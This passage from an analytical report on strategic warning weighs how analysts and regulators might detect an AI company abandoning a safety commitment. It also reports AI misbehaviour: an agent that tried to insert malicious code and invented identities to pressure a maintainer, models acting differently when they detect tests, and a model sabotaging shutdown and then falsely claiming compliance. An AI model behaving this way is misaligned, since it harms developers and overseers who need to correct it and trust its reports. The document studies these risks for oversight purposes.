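The researchers supplied the hypotheses in both studies, so neither tested whether the method helps people think of possibilities they would otherwise miss. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that, in a small sample of intelligence publications, the minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes, though this may be because more careful analysts were more likely to use them. On this evidence, Heuer's table is worth using to list possibilities and discard useless evidence, but not to calculate the answer.

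The results for devil's advocates are also mixed. Roberto (2012) describes an experiment in which groups solved a mystery better when one member was told to question assumptions. But *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that people who really disagreed prompted more and better solutions than people assigned to argue the other side. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, likewise concludes that an assigned devil's advocate helps a group far less than real dissent does. The regulator should therefore give the job to a colleague who already doubts the analyst's view, if there is one.

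Even a sincere dissenter can be ignored. Israel set up a devil's advocate unit in military intelligence after the surprise attack of 1973. In the three weeks before the October 2023 attack, the unit's head warned four times that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were written notes sent to decision-makers throughout the military and political leadership. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* reports that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff and that senior officials ignored its written assessments. The article recommends training all analysts to question assumptions instead of relying on lone contrarians.

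The unit may also have raised false alarms, but readers could ignore its notes without harm. The regulator could require whoever approves the April forecast to answer the dissenter's main objection in writing and say what evidence would change their own mind.

### What can existing warning systems see?

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has built the most explicit public warning scheme for AI. It covers loss of control, in which people can no longer prevent or reverse what an AI system does. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift from intended behaviour.

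The scheme's levels run from 0 to 5. At Level 0 nobody has seen any of the signs, and at Level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents and measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have failed and corrective measures do not work.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applied the scheme to the hacking incidents of summer 2026 and graded them at Level 2. In the think tank's view, the most serious incident took place during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The think tank found three of its seven indicators in this case.

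That grade is hard to reconcile with the scheme. The February table lists two or more indicators in the same system under Level 3, and three or more in a single case under Level 4. The case did not meet Level 4's other conditions, such as widespread incidents and measurable harm, but the table does not make clear whether a case must meet all of them. Two careful people could therefore grade the same incident differently. The levels also have no probabilities or error rates, so an official cannot use them in the cost-loss rule.

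Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer one number, arguing that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. Under the cost-loss rule, a 5% risk justifies spending up to 5% of the loss that a measure would avert. For a catastrophe, that could justify enormous spending, but only on a measure that would work, and the 5% figure doesn't help anyone choose between measures. They also acknowledge that by Level 4 dangerous systems may already be in wide use and may act too fast for people to contain them.

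Laws now require companies to report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

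These deadlines start only when the company knows about the incident. Anthropic found its summer cases by searching 141,006 past test runs after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. The earliest case dated from April, about three months earlier. California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and models that deceive their developers outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Many of the summer's incidents might not have qualified, because they began in tests and nobody reported any injuries. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that "loss of control" appears in both SB 53 and the European code, although policymakers have no shared, practical understanding of the term.

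Another part of SB 53 is more useful for the question about the 30-day promise. It requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders will therefore learn of an open change, but possibly not until a month after it is made. The rule would not reveal a company that stopped following its framework without changing the text.

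Outside evaluators could reveal how long a company tests its models, if the company lets them see when testing starts and ends. METR's long review at Anthropic examined internal data that no law requires a company to publish. But how much evaluators can learn depends on the terms they accept. When OpenAI asked METR to assess its models' behaviour after the attack on Hugging Face, the Institute for Security and Technology noted that the review would be brief and answer specific questions, not investigate every cause.

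AI can do some of the routine work, such as comparing each new version of a policy with the last. It is less likely to predict a decision to change the policy. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, found two main obstacles to predicting geopolitical events with AI. Such events are rare, so there is little data, and individual leaders' intentions are hard to model. Both obstacles also apply to a company whose chief executive can change its policy.

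### What if the company knows which signs people watch?

Once a company knows that analysts look for exceptions in its policy, it can wait to add one until the day it drops the promise. Suppose that, for a company that is going to drop its promise, this cuts the chance of seeing an early exception from 40% to 10%, while the false alarm rate stays at 5%. The likelihood ratio of an exception then falls from 8 to 2. Seeing no exception also becomes less reassuring, so the analyst's estimate on 1 April that the company will drop the promise should be 38% instead of the 29% that the old figures would give.

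A sign can mislead even when an adversary fakes nothing. Hamas stayed out of several rounds of fighting between Israel and another armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including one in May 2023. Michel Wyss writes in CTC Sentinel (2024) that there is some evidence Israeli policymakers took this as a sign that Hamas was holding back. But a group preparing a larger attack would also have had good reason to stay out.

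Heuer suggests noting beside each item how easily someone could conceal or fake it, and who would want to. A chief executive's reassurance is easy to fake. A launch date is harder to manipulate because customers and investors plan around it. Testers can say whether their contract has lapsed, unless it forbids them to. Signs that are hard to fake, or that someone outside the company controls, deserve more weight than signs the company can produce at will.

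AI models can also distort the warning signs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments in which models behaved differently when they inferred they were being tested. In other experiments they describe, safety training sometimes made models better at recognising tests and hiding unsafe behaviour. In early trials by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Some of the models Palisade tested later claimed to have complied, while describing what they had done to prevent the shutdown. A dangerous model that can recognise a test is almost as likely to behave well in it as a safe model. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore recommend continuous monitoring after release as well as testing beforehand.

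The analyst could keep some indicators secret so that the company does not know what to hide. But then outsiders could not tell whether the analyst had chosen those indicators before or after seeing the result. Leaving a sealed, dated copy of the list with someone else would solve that problem.
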